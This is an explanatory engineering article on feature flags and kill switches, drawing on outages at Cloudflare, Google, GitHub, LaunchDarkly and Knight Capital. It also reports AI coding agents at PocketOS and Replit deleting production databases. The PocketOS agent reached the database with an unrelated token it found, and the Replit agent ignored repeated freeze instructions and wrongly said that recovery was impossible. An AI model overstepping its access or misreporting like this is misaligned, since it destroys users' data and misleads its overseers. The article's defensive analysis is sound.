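PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses, lost its production database to an AI coding agent. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* quotes PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, who wrote that an agent in the programming tool Cursor deleted the database and its volume-level backups with a single call to Railway, the company's cloud provider. The outage lasted 30 hours. According to the AI Incident Database, the agent was working on a task in the staging environment and used an access token with broad permissions. Railway later helped recover the data.

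A flag can cover such actions only if the agent's tools check it. Gupta recommends a check before every tool call:

```
function runTool(name, input, user) {
  if (!flags.isOn("agent-tool-" + name, user, false)) {
    return "This tool is unavailable.";
  }
  return tools[name](input);
}
```

Removing a tool from the agent's list only at the start of a session leaves the tool available in sessions already in progress. Any agents that the first one starts must also go through the function that checks the flag, or the flag won't affect them.

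An agent can still bypass this check if it can run arbitrary commands and finds a password or token that lets it reach the database without the guarded tool. According to Gupta, the agent at PocketOS took an unrelated token from another file. The database and the cloud provider therefore need their own limits on what each token can do, and no token that an agent might find should give access to the backups.

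A kill switch can also act too late. Gupta presents a simulation in which an alert arrives after 15 seconds, an operator flips the kill switch after 22, and the agents stop after 26. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. A person reacting to an alert could hardly have stopped it, so the tool would have had to be off already.

Fortune (2026) describes a similar loss at a site that held years of course data. Because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, an automated cleanup erased the live system, including the database, instead of duplicates. The site's owner, Grigorev, recovered the data with help from Amazon's cloud support. He wrote that he had removed safety checks by letting the agent both make and carry out the changes.

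### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted the production database of an app that the software investor Jason Lemkin was building. GrowthBook's *Feature flags in AI-led development* claims that nobody could stop the agent "because there was no kill switch in place." GrowthBook sells a feature flag service, and published accounts of the incident provide little support for its claim.

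A flag guarding code in Lemkin's app would not have affected the deletion, because the agent ran the command directly. According to heise's *Artificial intelligence*, the agent's output gave the command as `npm run db:push`. Scripts with this name usually change a database's structure to match definitions in the code. Replit used the same database for preview, testing and production.

GrowthBook may have meant a switch that stops the agent itself. Someone would have had to use it before the command finished, but Lemkin apparently learned of the deletion too late. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* quotes Fast Company's account, in which he told the agent to freeze the code and later returned to find the records gone. GrowthBook also uses the case to argue that flags limit how many users a fault can reach. A 1% rollout would not have protected the data, because a single session deleted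 the records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

A control already in force could have worked. Lemkin's company SaaStr says he gave the agent eleven warnings in capital letters not to change anything, but Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze, according to the company. The freeze was only text in the agent's input. If Replit had made it a flag that every database tool checked, the tools would have blocked the command even with nobody watching. That supports putting flags on an agent's tools, but GrowthBook's claim is a different one, about stopping an agent that has already begun.

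Replit's main remedy, which needed no flag, was to give each app separate development and production databases and restrict the agent to the development one by default. With that separation, the same command would not have affected the production records.

Lemkin recovered his data from a backup, although the agent had told him this was impossible. Replit's *Data recovery* now lets customers restore a production database to an earlier moment, with seven days of history on its Core plan. This is clearly the right repair for a deleted database, but it would be the wrong one for the shop's 1,200 faulty orders because it would also remove the sound orders that came in afterward.

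## When using the switch causes the failure

Turning a flag off changes production and can break things that were working. On December 5, 2025, engineers at Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic between websites and their visitors, used a kill switch on an internal test tool. Within a minute, websites that account for about 28% of Cloudflare's HTTP traffic were returning errors, which continued for about 25 minutes.

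### Cloudflare's outage of December 5, 2025

That week, a serious vulnerability in React, a popular framework for building websites, had become public. Cloudflare's firewall inspects requests for attacks. So that it can do this, Cloudflare's proxy, the program that receives requests on a website's behalf, holds the body of each request in a memory buffer. According to Cloudflare (2025), engineers began using the company's gradual deployment system to raise the buffer size from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte so that the firewall could protect more React sites.

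During the rollout, they noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules couldn't handle the larger buffer. Nobody needed the tool at the time, and it had no effect on customers' traffic, so they turned it off. They made this second change through the global configuration system, which had no gradual mode and sent changes to every server within seconds.

The test tool was part of the firewall's rules. Each rule has a filter, which selects requests, and an action, such as "block," "log" or "skip." The "execute" action evaluates another set of rules, and Cloudflare used it to try out new rules before releasing them. The engineers applied the kill switch to one of these rules. They had used the kill switch in earlier incidents and were following the standard procedure, but nobody had applied it to a rule with an "execute" action before.

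The proxy correctly skipped the test rules. The error came afterward, in code that collected the results. This is a simplified version in JavaScript (the original is in a language called Lua):

```
const result = { action: rule.action };
if (!killed(rule)) {
  result.execute = runTestRules(rule);
}

// later, while collecting results
if (result.action === "execute") {
  result.execute.results = findResults(rule);  // fails if the rule was skipped
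}
```

Normally, running the test rules created the `execute` object. When the proxy skipped the rules, the object didn't exist, so trying to use it caused an error, and the visitor got an error page instead of the website.

The bug had been in the code for many years. It affected customers who were on the older of Cloudflare's two proxies and used its managed set of firewall rules. The newer proxy, written in Rust, didn't have the bug. Cloudflare notes that languages with strong type systems prevent this kind of mistake, because they check how a program uses its data before the program runs.

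After a longer outage 17 days earlier, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) listed "enabling more global kill switches for features" among the company's next steps. That plan is still reasonable after the December outage. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) strongly favors kill switches because they give engineers more ways to respond to the unexpected, but adds that every reliability feature adds complexity and can therefore fail in new ways.

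### Where the 25 minutes went

Cloudflare's timeline makes it possible to separate the time that the configuration system needed from the time that people needed.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Minutes since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 08:47 | The change begins to spread | – |
| 08:48 | It has reached the whole network | 1 |
| 08:50 | Automated alerts lead to a declared incident | 2 |
| 09:11 | Engineers revert the change | 21 |
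| 09:12 | The reversal has reached the whole network | 1 |

The change and its reversal each took about a minute to distribute. The 21 minutes between the alert and the reversal were spent diagnosing the fault, deciding what to do and getting access to the right tools. Instant distribution would have shortened the outage by only about two minutes.

Cloudflare says it identified the problem shortly after making the change, so diagnosis may account for only part of the 21 minutes. *Code Orange* (2025), a plan Cloudflare published two weeks later, attributes delays in both outages partly to security controls that kept engineers from tools they needed. Some internal systems were also unavailable because they depended on the network the engineers were trying to repair. Cloudflare doesn't say how many minutes each obstacle added.

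### A flag that Google disabled by mistake

Cloudflare's engineers meant to turn something off, but on May 19, 2025, a configuration change at Google Compute Engine, which rents out virtual machines, disabled a feature flag by mistake. Google Cloud's *Google Compute Engine (GCE) issue impacting multiple dependent GCP services across zones* (2025) explains that the flag controlled how one component reported the state of virtual machines to others. Safety checks should have forced a gradual rollout, but they failed to trigger, and the change spread rapidly.

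The fault affected Spot virtual machines, which are cheaper because Google can take them back when it needs the capacity. With the flag off, Spot machines that had begun to shut down couldn't finish. The resulting backlog slowed the creation, modification and deletion of every type of virtual machine in two large U.S. regions. At the worst point, the typical operation took minutes instead of seconds, and the slowest took hours. Machines already running continued to work.

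The incident lasted 8 hours and 42 minutes. Google's monitoring alerted engineers after 45 minutes, and they started the rollback 6 hours and 21 minutes after that. The rollback took 26 minutes, and the incident ended 70 minutes later. As at Cloudflare, most of the time passed between the alert and the decision to reverse the change. A backlog is also much harder to trace to a flag than an error on every request is, because it grows slowly and its symptoms appear in other products.

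Google paused further flag rollouts for the affected system while it audited the safety checks. It also promised to monitor the deletion of Spot machines more closely and to fix the scaling problems that the backlog had exposed.

Turning this flag off was dangerous because other components relied on the behavior it controlled. A team that assumes "off" is always safe may put fewer checks on disabling a flag than on enabling it. That makes sense for a week-old feature that 1% of customers use, but not once the rest of the system depends on the feature.

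### Staged and instant flag changes

A system that can turn off a faulty feature everywhere within seconds can spread a faulty flag change just as quickly. Rolling out flag changes in stages limits the damage from a faulty change, but it also delays shutting off a faulty feature.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers both options in AppConfig, its service for distributing settings and flags. *Using predefined deployment strategies* (2026) recommends applying a change to another 20% of machines every six minutes, over 30 minutes in all. AppConfig then monitors for alarms for another 30 minutes and automatically rolls the change back if one goes off. The "AllAtOnce" strategy applies the change everywhere immediately, then monitors for alarms for ten minutes.

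For the online shop, which gets 1,000 delivery-price requests a minute, the table compares an instant flag change with one that reaches a fifth of the machines immediately and another fifth every six minutes.

| Situation | Failed requests, instant change | Failed requests, staged change |
|---|---|---|
| The new function fails on 20% of requests, and turning it off works | Almost none | 2,400 |
| Nothing was wrong, but turning the flag off breaks every request; automatic rollback after 3 minutes | 3,000 | 600 |
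| The same, but people need 25 minutes to roll back | 25,000 | 13,000 |

In the first row, the instant change is better, because the staged one leaves the faulty function running on some machines for another 24 minutes. In the second, staging is better. In the third, staging only about halves the damage, because the bad change keeps spreading while people look for the cause. A staged change therefore needs an automatic stop.

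How quickly a switch takes effect should depend on whether something is already going wrong. Cloudflare's test tool wasn't harming anyone, so switching it off more slowly would have done little more than delay the buffer rollout. In its plan, Cloudflare acknowledges that near-instant changes are useful in many cases but says they are "rarely necessary."

In a talk summarized in Grosch's *DEV Track Spotlight*, AWS's Steve Rice called instant changes in production an anti-pattern, meaning a common practice that tends to cause trouble. AWS requires at least 30 minutes of deployment and observation for any of its own configuration changes. "Feature flags are very seductive," Rice said, because people assume they can always flip a flag back.

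That is harder to accept when a fault is losing orders every second. *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering*, by Walcer, Guliani and colleagues, recommends that every service at Google have a "Big Red Button," a simple action that reverses whatever caused the trouble. Google once narrowly avoided a major outage because an engineer unplugged a desktop computer before a bad change spread from it.

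But Walcer and colleagues also advise matching the risk of a remedy to the severity of the outage. Skipping the usual checks does less further damage when everything is already broken. During a 15-minute YouTube outage in 2016, engineers tried a risky load-shedding procedure, which rejects some requests to relieve overloaded servers. It didn't end the outage and caused further failures.

A very short trial may be a good compromise in an emergency. The shop could turn the flag off on 1% of its machines, wait one minute and then turn it off everywhere. If the new function is failing on 20% of requests, the delay causes about 200 more failures. The trial covers only about ten requests, but if all ten fail, that is enough reason not to turn the flag off everywhere. The check has to compare the machines with the flag off to the rest. If any alarm turns the flag back on, an alarm from the original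 fault may restore the faulty function.

Turning a flag on for only some users doesn't always limit the harm. In September 2025, GitHub partially rolled out a flag meant to relax a rate limiter, which restricts how many requests the service accepts. The flag made the limiter's configuration invalid, and GitHub (2025) reports that the limiter then rejected all requests. Most features of Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant, were degraded for 25 minutes. Service recovered as soon as GitHub reverted the flag. The limiter was global, so its failure also affected users who didn't have the flag.

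Staging also can't help when a change bypasses it, as happened in Google's May incident. On July 8, 2026, an automated process at GitHub changed a configuration value on virtual machines across several environments that serve enterprise customers. GitHub's safeguard against changing this value on running machines did not cover that kind of update (GitHub, 2026). The incident lasted just over seven hours, partly because engineers had to correct and check the value on many machines.

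Some faults stay hidden through every stage of a deployment. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) describes a defect that went unnoticed for months, until heavy traffic coincided with the loss of about 14% of server capacity. The fault behind the June 2025 Google Cloud outage also went undetected during a staged deployment. Cloudflare's December bug was old, but it would have been much easier to catch because using the kill switch triggered it immediately on any affected server.

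### What Cloudflare changed

Cloudflare called its recovery program "Code Orange: Fail Small" and gave it priority over all other work. The central task was to release configuration changes in stages, as the company already did with new software, which goes first to its own employees and then to customers, starting with free users.

In spring 2026, Cloudflare announced that it had finished the work that would have prevented both outages. A new system called Snapstone packages a configuration change and releases it gradually, with monitoring and automatic rollback. Teams can use it for data files like the one behind the November outage and control flags like the one involved in the December outage. Cloudflare says that "in most cases" internal configuration changes no longer reach the whole network instantly.

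Cloudflare also changed its software to keep the last working configuration, where possible, when it can't use a new one. If there is no working version, each service either lets traffic through without the missing feature ("fail open") or stops it ("fail close"), depending on which would do less harm. Letting traffic past a bot detector is usually better than an outage, but failing open could be dangerous for a check on who may see private records.

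Cloudflare built backup routes for engineers to get authorization to 18 key services, to shorten the part of the outage that took 21 minutes if it happens again. The earlier emergency routes gave access to few tools, and only a handful of people could use them. More than 200 people practiced using the new routes in a drill on April 7, 2026.

The company also wrote its engineering standards into a set of rules called the Codex, which AI reviewers apply to code changes. One rule requires services to check that the systems they rely on are in an expected state. Cloudflare claims these rules would have stopped both faults before the code merged, but this is easier to claim in hindsight because the company turns lessons from incidents into new rules.

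Making a change gradually can limit how far a failure spreads, but recovery can still be slow. On February 20, 2026, during the program, Cloudflare mistakenly withdrew some customers' internet addresses, which made their services unreachable. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, report that the change spread step by step, so engineers stopped it after about 1,100 of 4,306 address blocks. But the incident lasted 6 hours and 7 minutes, mostly because restoring those blocks took so long. A software bug had also removed the settings for about 300 of them, which engineers had to restore by hand.

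### When the flag service fails too

A kill switch needs a working flag service, a person who can log in to it and a connection to the running program. The outage that prompts someone to use the switch may have broken any of these.

LaunchDarkly, the flag vendor, lost all three to some degree on October 20, 2025. Late the previous evening, AWS had a major failure in its Northern Virginia region. AWS traces the failure to the DNS records that other programs use to find a database service on the network. LaunchDarkly relied on that service and several others in the region. According to LaunchDarkly, its web application and programming interface gradually became unavailable in its U.S. commercial environment, and affected customers couldn't log in or manage flags.

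The service that delivers flag values to servers was still working at that stage, but LaunchDarkly's recovery work caused it to fail the next day. At 11:48 a.m. Pacific time, a change meant to reduce load sent traffic through an older route whose caches were empty. Customers' programs kept trying to reconnect and overwhelmed the delivery service. The connection error rate reached about 99% worldwide for LaunchDarkly's server-side SDKs, the code that fetches flag values inside customers' programs. The last streaming connections, which stay open so that programs receive flag changes immediately, recovered shortly after midnight, more than 12 hours later.

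A shop that ran on AWS in Northern Virginia might have wanted to turn off non-essential features that night to save capacity, but its flag vendor was having problems at the same time and for the same reason. Choosing a kill switch therefore includes asking the vendor which cloud region it depends on.

Programs can keep running when the flag service fails. During another outage, on July 10, 2026, LaunchDarkly told customers in *Web application unavailable and flag delivery evaluations have elevated failure rate* (2026) that their programs should keep the last known values if they had stored them, and otherwise use the fallback values in the code. But if a faulty feature was on when the service failed, it stays on wherever the program still has the old value.

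The July outage also left a less visible problem. Programs that tried to connect that morning sometimes got an authorization error, after which some SDKs permanently stopped trying. LaunchDarkly (2026) warned that the affected programs might receive no flag updates until someone restarted them, and it kept the notice open until July 29. Until that restart, an engineer could have turned a flag off in a working control panel while the program kept using the old value. Restarting is a common response to trouble, but programs that teams restarted or redeployed during the outage were among those at risk.

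GitHub's internal flag service failed in a similar way on June 15, 2026. GitHub's *Multiple services have elevated errors and endpoint failures when checking feature flags* (2026) attributes the failure to a temporary error from which the flag service didn't recover. About 83% of requests to an analytics service guarded by a flag failed for 44 minutes. GitHub ended the failure by removing the flag from the code and deploying the change, the slow process that a flag is supposed to avoid. It then changed its flag software to retry any error not known to be permanent.

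Even when the flag service works, operators may be unable to log in to it. During Cloudflare's November outage, customers who weren't already logged in couldn't reach its control panel, because the login page used Turnstile, Cloudflare's check that a visitor is human, which was also down. Communication can fail for the same reason. Walcer and colleagues write that when a Google fault logged out millions of users in 2017, teams had expected to coordinate the repair over Google's own chat and video services.

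### Testing the switch before an emergency

An engineer can test a kill switch at a quiet time, when few users are affected and colleagues are ready to help. AWS's *REL05-BP07 Implement emergency levers* recommends testing the critical parts of a system while such a control is in use, and setting clear criteria for when to use it and when to stop. The shop's team would turn the new checkout off, place real test orders at realistic traffic levels, and check that the shop can still take payments and book couriers. The team should repeat the test regularly, because old code can stop working as the rest of the program changes.

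The test should also confirm that the new code doesn't run when the flag is off. In April 2026, GitHub's new code for merging changes ran even though it was behind a flag for an unreleased feature, because the guard was incomplete. This affected 2,804 pull requests, according to a GitHub executive quoted in The Stack. GitHub's monitoring didn't detect the problem because the merges produced wrong results but the service stayed available.

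Cloudflare's outage also shows why a team should test every type of target. Its kill switch had worked on other rules, and successful use in past incidents said little about "execute" rules. A test could go through all the actions automatically:

```
for (const action of allRuleActions) {
  const rule = createRule(action);
  killSwitch.disable(rule);
  expect(sendRequest(rule).status).toBe(200);  // 200 means success
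}
```

The test sends a complete request through the proxy. A test that checked only whether the proxy skipped the rule would have passed in Cloudflare's case, because the failure came later. The test takes its actions from a list in the program, so any new type of action is tested automatically. The team should also run the test on every version of the software still in use, since only Cloudflare's older proxy had the bug.

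This matters even more when agents add flags faster than people can rehearse each one. The shop could group its flags by what they control, such as a page, a background job or an agent's tool. It could then test each group automatically and run live drills only for its most important switches.

In a live drill, someone who didn't build the feature should find the right flag, get permission and turn it off for a small group of users. The team should time each step separately. If approval takes 15 minutes and distribution takes 10 seconds, a faster flag service won't help much. The drill should continue until the old behavior is back, because a flag can change in the control panel without reaching every program. Between drills, the team can check for this by changing a harmless flag every day and having each machine report its value. Machines that still report yesterday's value have lost contact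 with the flag service.

The switch must also stay off. On July 25, 2026, engineers at OpenAI rolled back a faulty configuration that had disrupted ChatGPT and other products. They tried to block it from returning, but OpenAI says a bug in the deployment system kept the block from working properly. About an hour and a half later, an automated deployment reapplied the configuration and caused a second disruption, which lasted about 34 minutes. A team can test a flag for this problem by turning it off during a scheduled rollout and confirming that the schedule doesn't turn it back on.

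Finally, the team needs a way to operate the switch without the normal control panel. The simplest is a file of overrides on each machine, which the program checks before it uses the flag service's value:

```
function isOn(flagName, user, fallback) {
  const forced = localOverrides[flagName];   // from a file on this machine
  if (forced !== undefined) return forced;
  return flags.isOn(flagName, user, fallback);
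}
```

The program has to reread the file every few seconds, and the team needs a way to change it on all machines without relying on the flag vendor or the company's usual login. Edit access to the file also needs to be restricted, since anyone who has it can turn features on or off. Surfing Complexity treats default access to emergency tools as a trade-off between security and reliability. Giving more people access shortens outages but makes misuse easier. After the emergency, someone has to delete the override, or the program will keep using it instead of the flag service's value.

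## Knight Capital and the danger of reusing a flag

On August 1, 2012, the U.S. trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because the same flag started a new program on seven of its servers and a long-abandoned program on the eighth. Knight had given an old flag a new meaning, a practice known as flag repurposing, instead of creating a new one.

The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission's case against the firm. Knight paid $12 million without admitting or denying the findings.

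### Parent and child orders

Knight's order router, SMARS, received orders from other parts of the firm's trading system and sent them to stock exchanges and other trading venues. It could split each incoming "parent" order into smaller "child" orders, depending on how many shares each venue had available. For example, it might split a parent order for 1,000 shares into five child orders of 200. The router had to count the shares as it bought them so that it would stop at 1,000.

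Power Peg was an old SMARS function that sent child orders in this way. Knight stopped using it in 2003 but left the code on its servers, where an order with the right flag could still start it. In 2005, Knight moved the share counter to an earlier point in SMARS so that another application could use it, and nobody retested Power Peg afterward. The SEC doesn't reproduce the code, but the effect was roughly this:

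```
// Before 2005: count again before each child order
while (sharesFilled(parent) < parent.shares) {
  sendChildOrder(parent);
}

// After 2005: the count happens once, before the loop
const filled = sharesFilled(parent);
while (filled < parent.shares) {
  sendChildOrder(parent);
}
```

In the second version, `filled` never changes, so the loop never ends. The fault did no harm for seven years because nobody used Power Peg.

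### One flag, two programs

The New York Stock Exchange planned to open its Retail Liquidity Program, which offered better prices on small investors' orders, on August 1, 2012. To take part, Knight wrote new code that was meant to replace Power Peg and used Power Peg's old flag. On July 27, Knight began copying the code to its eight SMARS servers, a few at a time over several days. A technician missed one server, and nobody noticed. Knight didn't require a second person to check the work.

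| Code on the server | Flag not set | Flag set to "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 2005 change | Power Peg doesn't run | Power Peg runs and stops when the order is full |
| After the 2005 change (still on the eighth server) | Power Peg doesn't run | Power Peg runs and doesn't stop |
| July 2012 version (on the other seven) | The new program doesn't run | The new program runs |

The danger came from combining the flag with the old code on the eighth server. Checking the flag alone would not have revealed the problem, because "yes" was the correct value for these orders, and the old code was harmless until an order carried the flag. Copying the new code to a few servers at a time didn't expose the problem either, presumably because no flagged orders arrived until the exchange's program opened.

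Knight's flag was sent with each order and did not come from a flag service, so engineers had no control panel for turning it off on every server. They would have had to stop whatever part of the system set the flag, or stop the orders themselves.

### Forty-five minutes of trading

The first signs of trouble were emails that an internal system began sending at about 8:01 a.m., in response to some customers' orders for trading before the 9:30 a.m. market opening. The system sent 97 of these emails to a group of employees, and they mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled." Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and its staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. Nobody acted on them before the opening or used them afterward to find the fault.

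Once the market opened, 212 parent orders reached Power Peg. In about 45 minutes, they led to more than 4 million executions (completed trades), or nearly 19,000 per parent order, covering more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 of the stocks. In the other 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it didn't own and would have to buy back.

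In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. Some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones.

Dividing the loss by the length of the incident gives its average cost:

$460 million ÷ 45 minutes ≈ $10.2 million per minute

The real loss didn't build up so evenly. More servers ran Power Peg later in the incident, and the final amount also depended on the prices at which Knight closed its positions.

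Many accounts of the case give a loss of $440 million, an early estimate reported in The New York Times' *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (2012). According to WatersTechnology's *Algo Error Damage Apparent as Knight Releases Q3 Results*, the firm later raised it to $461.1 million, which consisted of a $457.6 million trading loss and related costs.

Knight survived the loss by selling about 70% of itself to a group of investors, and it merged with another trading company, GETCO, the following year. Mahdavi-Hezaveh and colleagues put the loss at nearly $400 million and mistakenly write that it bankrupted the firm.

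### Why removing the new code made things worse

Knight's engineers looked for the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt to stop it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This was understandable because the new code was the obvious recent change. But the older code left on those servers still contained Power Peg, and incoming orders still carried the flag, so more parent orders started Power Peg there too. The SEC found that this made the problem worse, but didn't say when the engineers removed the code or how much the removal added to the loss.

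A rollback restores the old code but not the data that code reads. Knight's old version had run safely for years because no order had the flag set. By August 1 some orders did, so rolling back to that version was no longer safe.

When old and new code give the same flag different meanings, a team therefore has to reverse the release in a particular order:

1. Stop setting the flag on new orders.
2. Confirm that no flagged orders are still arriving or waiting.
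3. Put the old code back.

At Knight, the first step would have kept new orders from starting Power Peg. It would probably not have stopped the parent orders already in progress, because Power Peg had lost the count it used to determine when to finish. To stop those orders, someone had to shut down the affected server or disconnect the router from the market.

To release the new program safely, a team has to install the code on every server and confirm that all of them are running the new version before it starts setting the flag. The order would matter much less with a new flag, because the old code would not respond to it.

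### Which single change would have prevented the loss?

Several independent weaknesses had to coincide for the failure to happen. Knight had left dead code in place, reused the flag that activated it, and deployed the replacement code incompletely. It also had no automatic limit to stop the orders and no procedure for disconnecting the router. The table separates the SEC's findings about possible remedies from inferences based on them.

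| Change | Likely effect | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Retest Power Peg in 2005 | Reveals the broken counter | The SEC found that a retest could have revealed it; that a repair would have prevented the loss is inference |
| Delete Power Peg in an earlier release | Leaves the flag nothing to start | Inference |
| Create a new flag | The old code ignores it | Inference |
| Have a second person check the deployment | Reveals the missed server | The SEC found that this could have averted the events |
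| Monitor the 97 emails | Reveals the fault before the opening | The SEC found that this could have prevented the events |
| Stop orders automatically at a limit | Makes the loss much smaller | The SEC found the limits inadequate; the size of the effect is inference |
| Set clear rules for disconnecting | Ends the incident sooner | The SEC found that Knight needed them; the time saved is inference |

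When it announced the settlement, the SEC (2013) named two "critical technology missteps," the 2005 code change and the 2012 deployment. The blog post *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure* (2013) calls the lack of testing in 2005 the biggest failure and the missing second check perhaps the least serious. Neither source singles out the reuse of the flag.

But a new flag looks like the best single fix, because it would have worked even though the deployment failed. The eighth server would presumably have handled the orders normally, so some customers would have missed the exchange's new program. Removing the new code from the other seven servers would also have been harmless. A second check would have depended on someone noticing the missed server, and the emails depended on someone reading them.

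Deleting Power Peg would have been just as effective if Knight had done it earlier and on every server. Knight planned to delete it in July 2012, but as part of the same deployment that missed the eighth server. The SEC doesn't explain why Knight reused the flag. In systems that pass messages in a fixed format, adding a field can mean changing every program that reads those messages, so reusing an existing field is tempting.

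An automatic limit is the best protection against faults nobody predicted. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but exceeding it didn't stop any trading. The firm's main monitoring tool relied on a person watching it, didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the position growing when the market opened but couldn't quickly tell where it came from, because the same account held positions from other sources.

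The final loss was about 7% of the $6.65 billion in unwanted positions. At that ratio, automatically stopping at $100 million in positions would have limited the loss to about $7 million. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for certain strategies in one of its trading groups.

The 2013 blog post disputes that the router needed its own controls. It argues that code called only by other code doesn't normally repeat the caller's checks, just as a program doesn't ask for a customer's password again at every step. That is a fair point about incoming orders, but the 212 parent orders were valid, and the fault lay in the millions of child orders that SMARS created from them. Earlier checks couldn't have caught orders that didn't exist yet. The SEC suggested comparing the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it, which would have shown the mismatch almost immediately.

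Knight's lack of a procedure for disconnecting the router was expensive because diagnosis took so long. At the average rate of loss, a rule to disconnect it after ten minutes without an explanation would have kept the loss to about $100 million. The rule would also have removed the pressure to try repairs on a live system.

Knight had missed an earlier chance to review its controls more broadly. In October 2011, one of its trading desks mistakenly used leftover test data to quote prices, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that system, but the SEC found that it didn't consider whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

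### One name, one meaning

Each new behavior should therefore get a new flag name. A reused name is dangerous as long as any copy of the old code could still read it, including versions the team might roll back to.

This is harder to guarantee with phone apps than it was at Knight, which had only eight servers to check. LaunchDarkly's *Deprecating flags* describes companies with "a long tail of customers using older versions" of their applications. LaunchDarkly hides deprecated flags from the team's main list but keeps evaluating them for those customers.

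Suppose our online shop once had a flag named `express-delivery` that showed an offer of free next-day delivery in its phone app. The promotion ended, and the developers removed the code from later versions. Two years later, another developer reuses the name for a paid courier service. When the shop turns the flag on, customers with the current app see the paid service, but those who haven't updated see the old promotion. The shop can't install the new version on their phones, so the only quick remedy is to turn the flag off, which also removes the courier service for everyone.

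### How an agent could choose the wrong flag

An AI agent could make the same mistake while trying to keep the code tidy. Suppose a developer asks it to put this year's checkout redesign behind a flag and release it to 10% of customers. The agent searches the code and finds a flag named `new-checkout`. The name fits, but the flag belongs to last year's redesign, which all customers now use.

If the agent puts the new code behind that flag, the new redesign reaches every customer as soon as the code is deployed, because the flag is already fully on. If the agent then lowers the flag to 10%, the other 90% of customers return to the checkout from before last year's redesign. The team also can't turn off the new redesign alone, because switching off the flag disables both redesigns.

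Some tools for agents have encouraged them to look for existing flags. Unleash, a feature flag company, offers an MCP server, a program that gives agents access to its service through the Model Context Protocol. An earlier version included a tool to find existing flags and "encourage reuse," according to Glama's *detect_flag*. The tool gave the agent instructions for matching a planned change against flag names, recent commits and nearby code, and for scoring the candidates. It ran automatically before the server recommended a new flag.

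Reusing a flag makes sense when it already guards the feature the agent is editing. For example, a second fix to a checkout page usually belongs behind the same flag as the first. But a similar name is weak evidence that a flag guards the same feature, and a search of the current code can't show what the flag controls in older versions still on customers' phones.

Unleash has since replaced this tool with a general search, but the choice of flag still matters. The current server's tools create a flag only if none with the given name exists. If one exists, a request to release it replaces its current targets in that environment. An agent that picks a name already in use may change a live feature by mistake when trying to set up a new one. Where a team requires approval, a person must accept the change first, but a request to set `new-checkout` to 10% could easily look correct.

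PostHog, which sells product analytics and feature flags, has a safer default for agents that create experiments. In instructions that appear in Tessl's *creating experiments*, it tells the agent to "infer a new key unless the user names an existing flag," where the key is the flag's name in the code. The agent may still invent a descriptive key that somebody used and deleted years ago. These risks are inferred from how the tools work, not from reported incidents.

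### What flag services prevent

Flag services offer some protection against reused names, but it varies by service and usually ends when someone deletes the old flag. Most let a team archive a flag before deleting it, which takes the flag out of use but keeps its record. LaunchDarkly's *Archiving old flags* and Harness' *Archive a feature flag* both say that a new flag can't have the same name as an archived one. Eppo allows this reuse but warns that programs still using the old key will receive the new flag's settings.

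Blocking reused names can confuse a developer or agent, who may get an error about a duplicate name but not find the duplicate. LaunchDarkly notes that an archived flag appears in a search only if the user filters for archived flags. The right response is to choose another name rather than restore or delete the archived flag.

LaunchDarkly generally advises against deleting flags, partly because deletion frees a flag's name for reuse. Unleash's *Feature flags* warns that a new flag with a deleted flag's name may reactivate old code. Unleash previously let users archive a flag but never delete it completely, according to earlier documentation quoted in GitLab's *Support Archive Feature Flag*. Unleash's current MCP server can't delete flags either, although it can revive archived ones.

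PostHog also allows reuse after deletion. Its *Troubleshooting and FAQs* describes deleting a flag and giving its key to a new experiment to run the experiment without changing the code, though the company generally recommends against using existing flags this way. The strictest rule is in CloudBees' *Deleting feature flags*, which covers the company's older Rollout product. Rollout customers who want to reuse a deleted flag's name have to ask CloudBees for help.

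None of these rules would have stopped Knight's mistake, however. They prevent someone from creating a second flag with the same name, but Knight wrote new code that gave an existing flag a different meaning. A flag service can't detect that kind of reuse, but a reviewer can by checking whether each flag that guards code in an agent's change is new and, if not, whether it already controls the same feature.

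A naming pattern makes accidental reuse less likely. Unleash can require every new flag name in a project to follow a pattern, and suggests including the team, the feature and a ticket number, as in `blue.fast-checkout.64`. The ticket number helps because two developers who both think of "fast-checkout" are unlikely to have the same ticket.

Before creating a flag, a developer or an agent can also search the code's history for the proposed name:

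```
git log --all --oneline -S"express-delivery"
```

This lists the commits that added or removed the text, even years ago. Any result means the name has probably had another use. The search has to cover every repository that reads flags from the same service, because the shop's phone app and website may be in different repositories. Unleash also lists flags that running programs request but that don't exist in the service, which can reveal code that still checks a deleted flag.

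## How flags go stale and what they cost

A release flag is no longer needed once every user has the new feature, but the guard and the old code stay in the program until somebody removes them. Removal has no natural deadline, because the software works just as well if the team waits another week, and the team usually has something more urgent to do. *On the Removal of Feature Toggles* (Hoyos, Abdalkareem and colleagues, 2021) quotes an engineer at the Center for Open Science whose team removes flags when its members "have time to remove" them.

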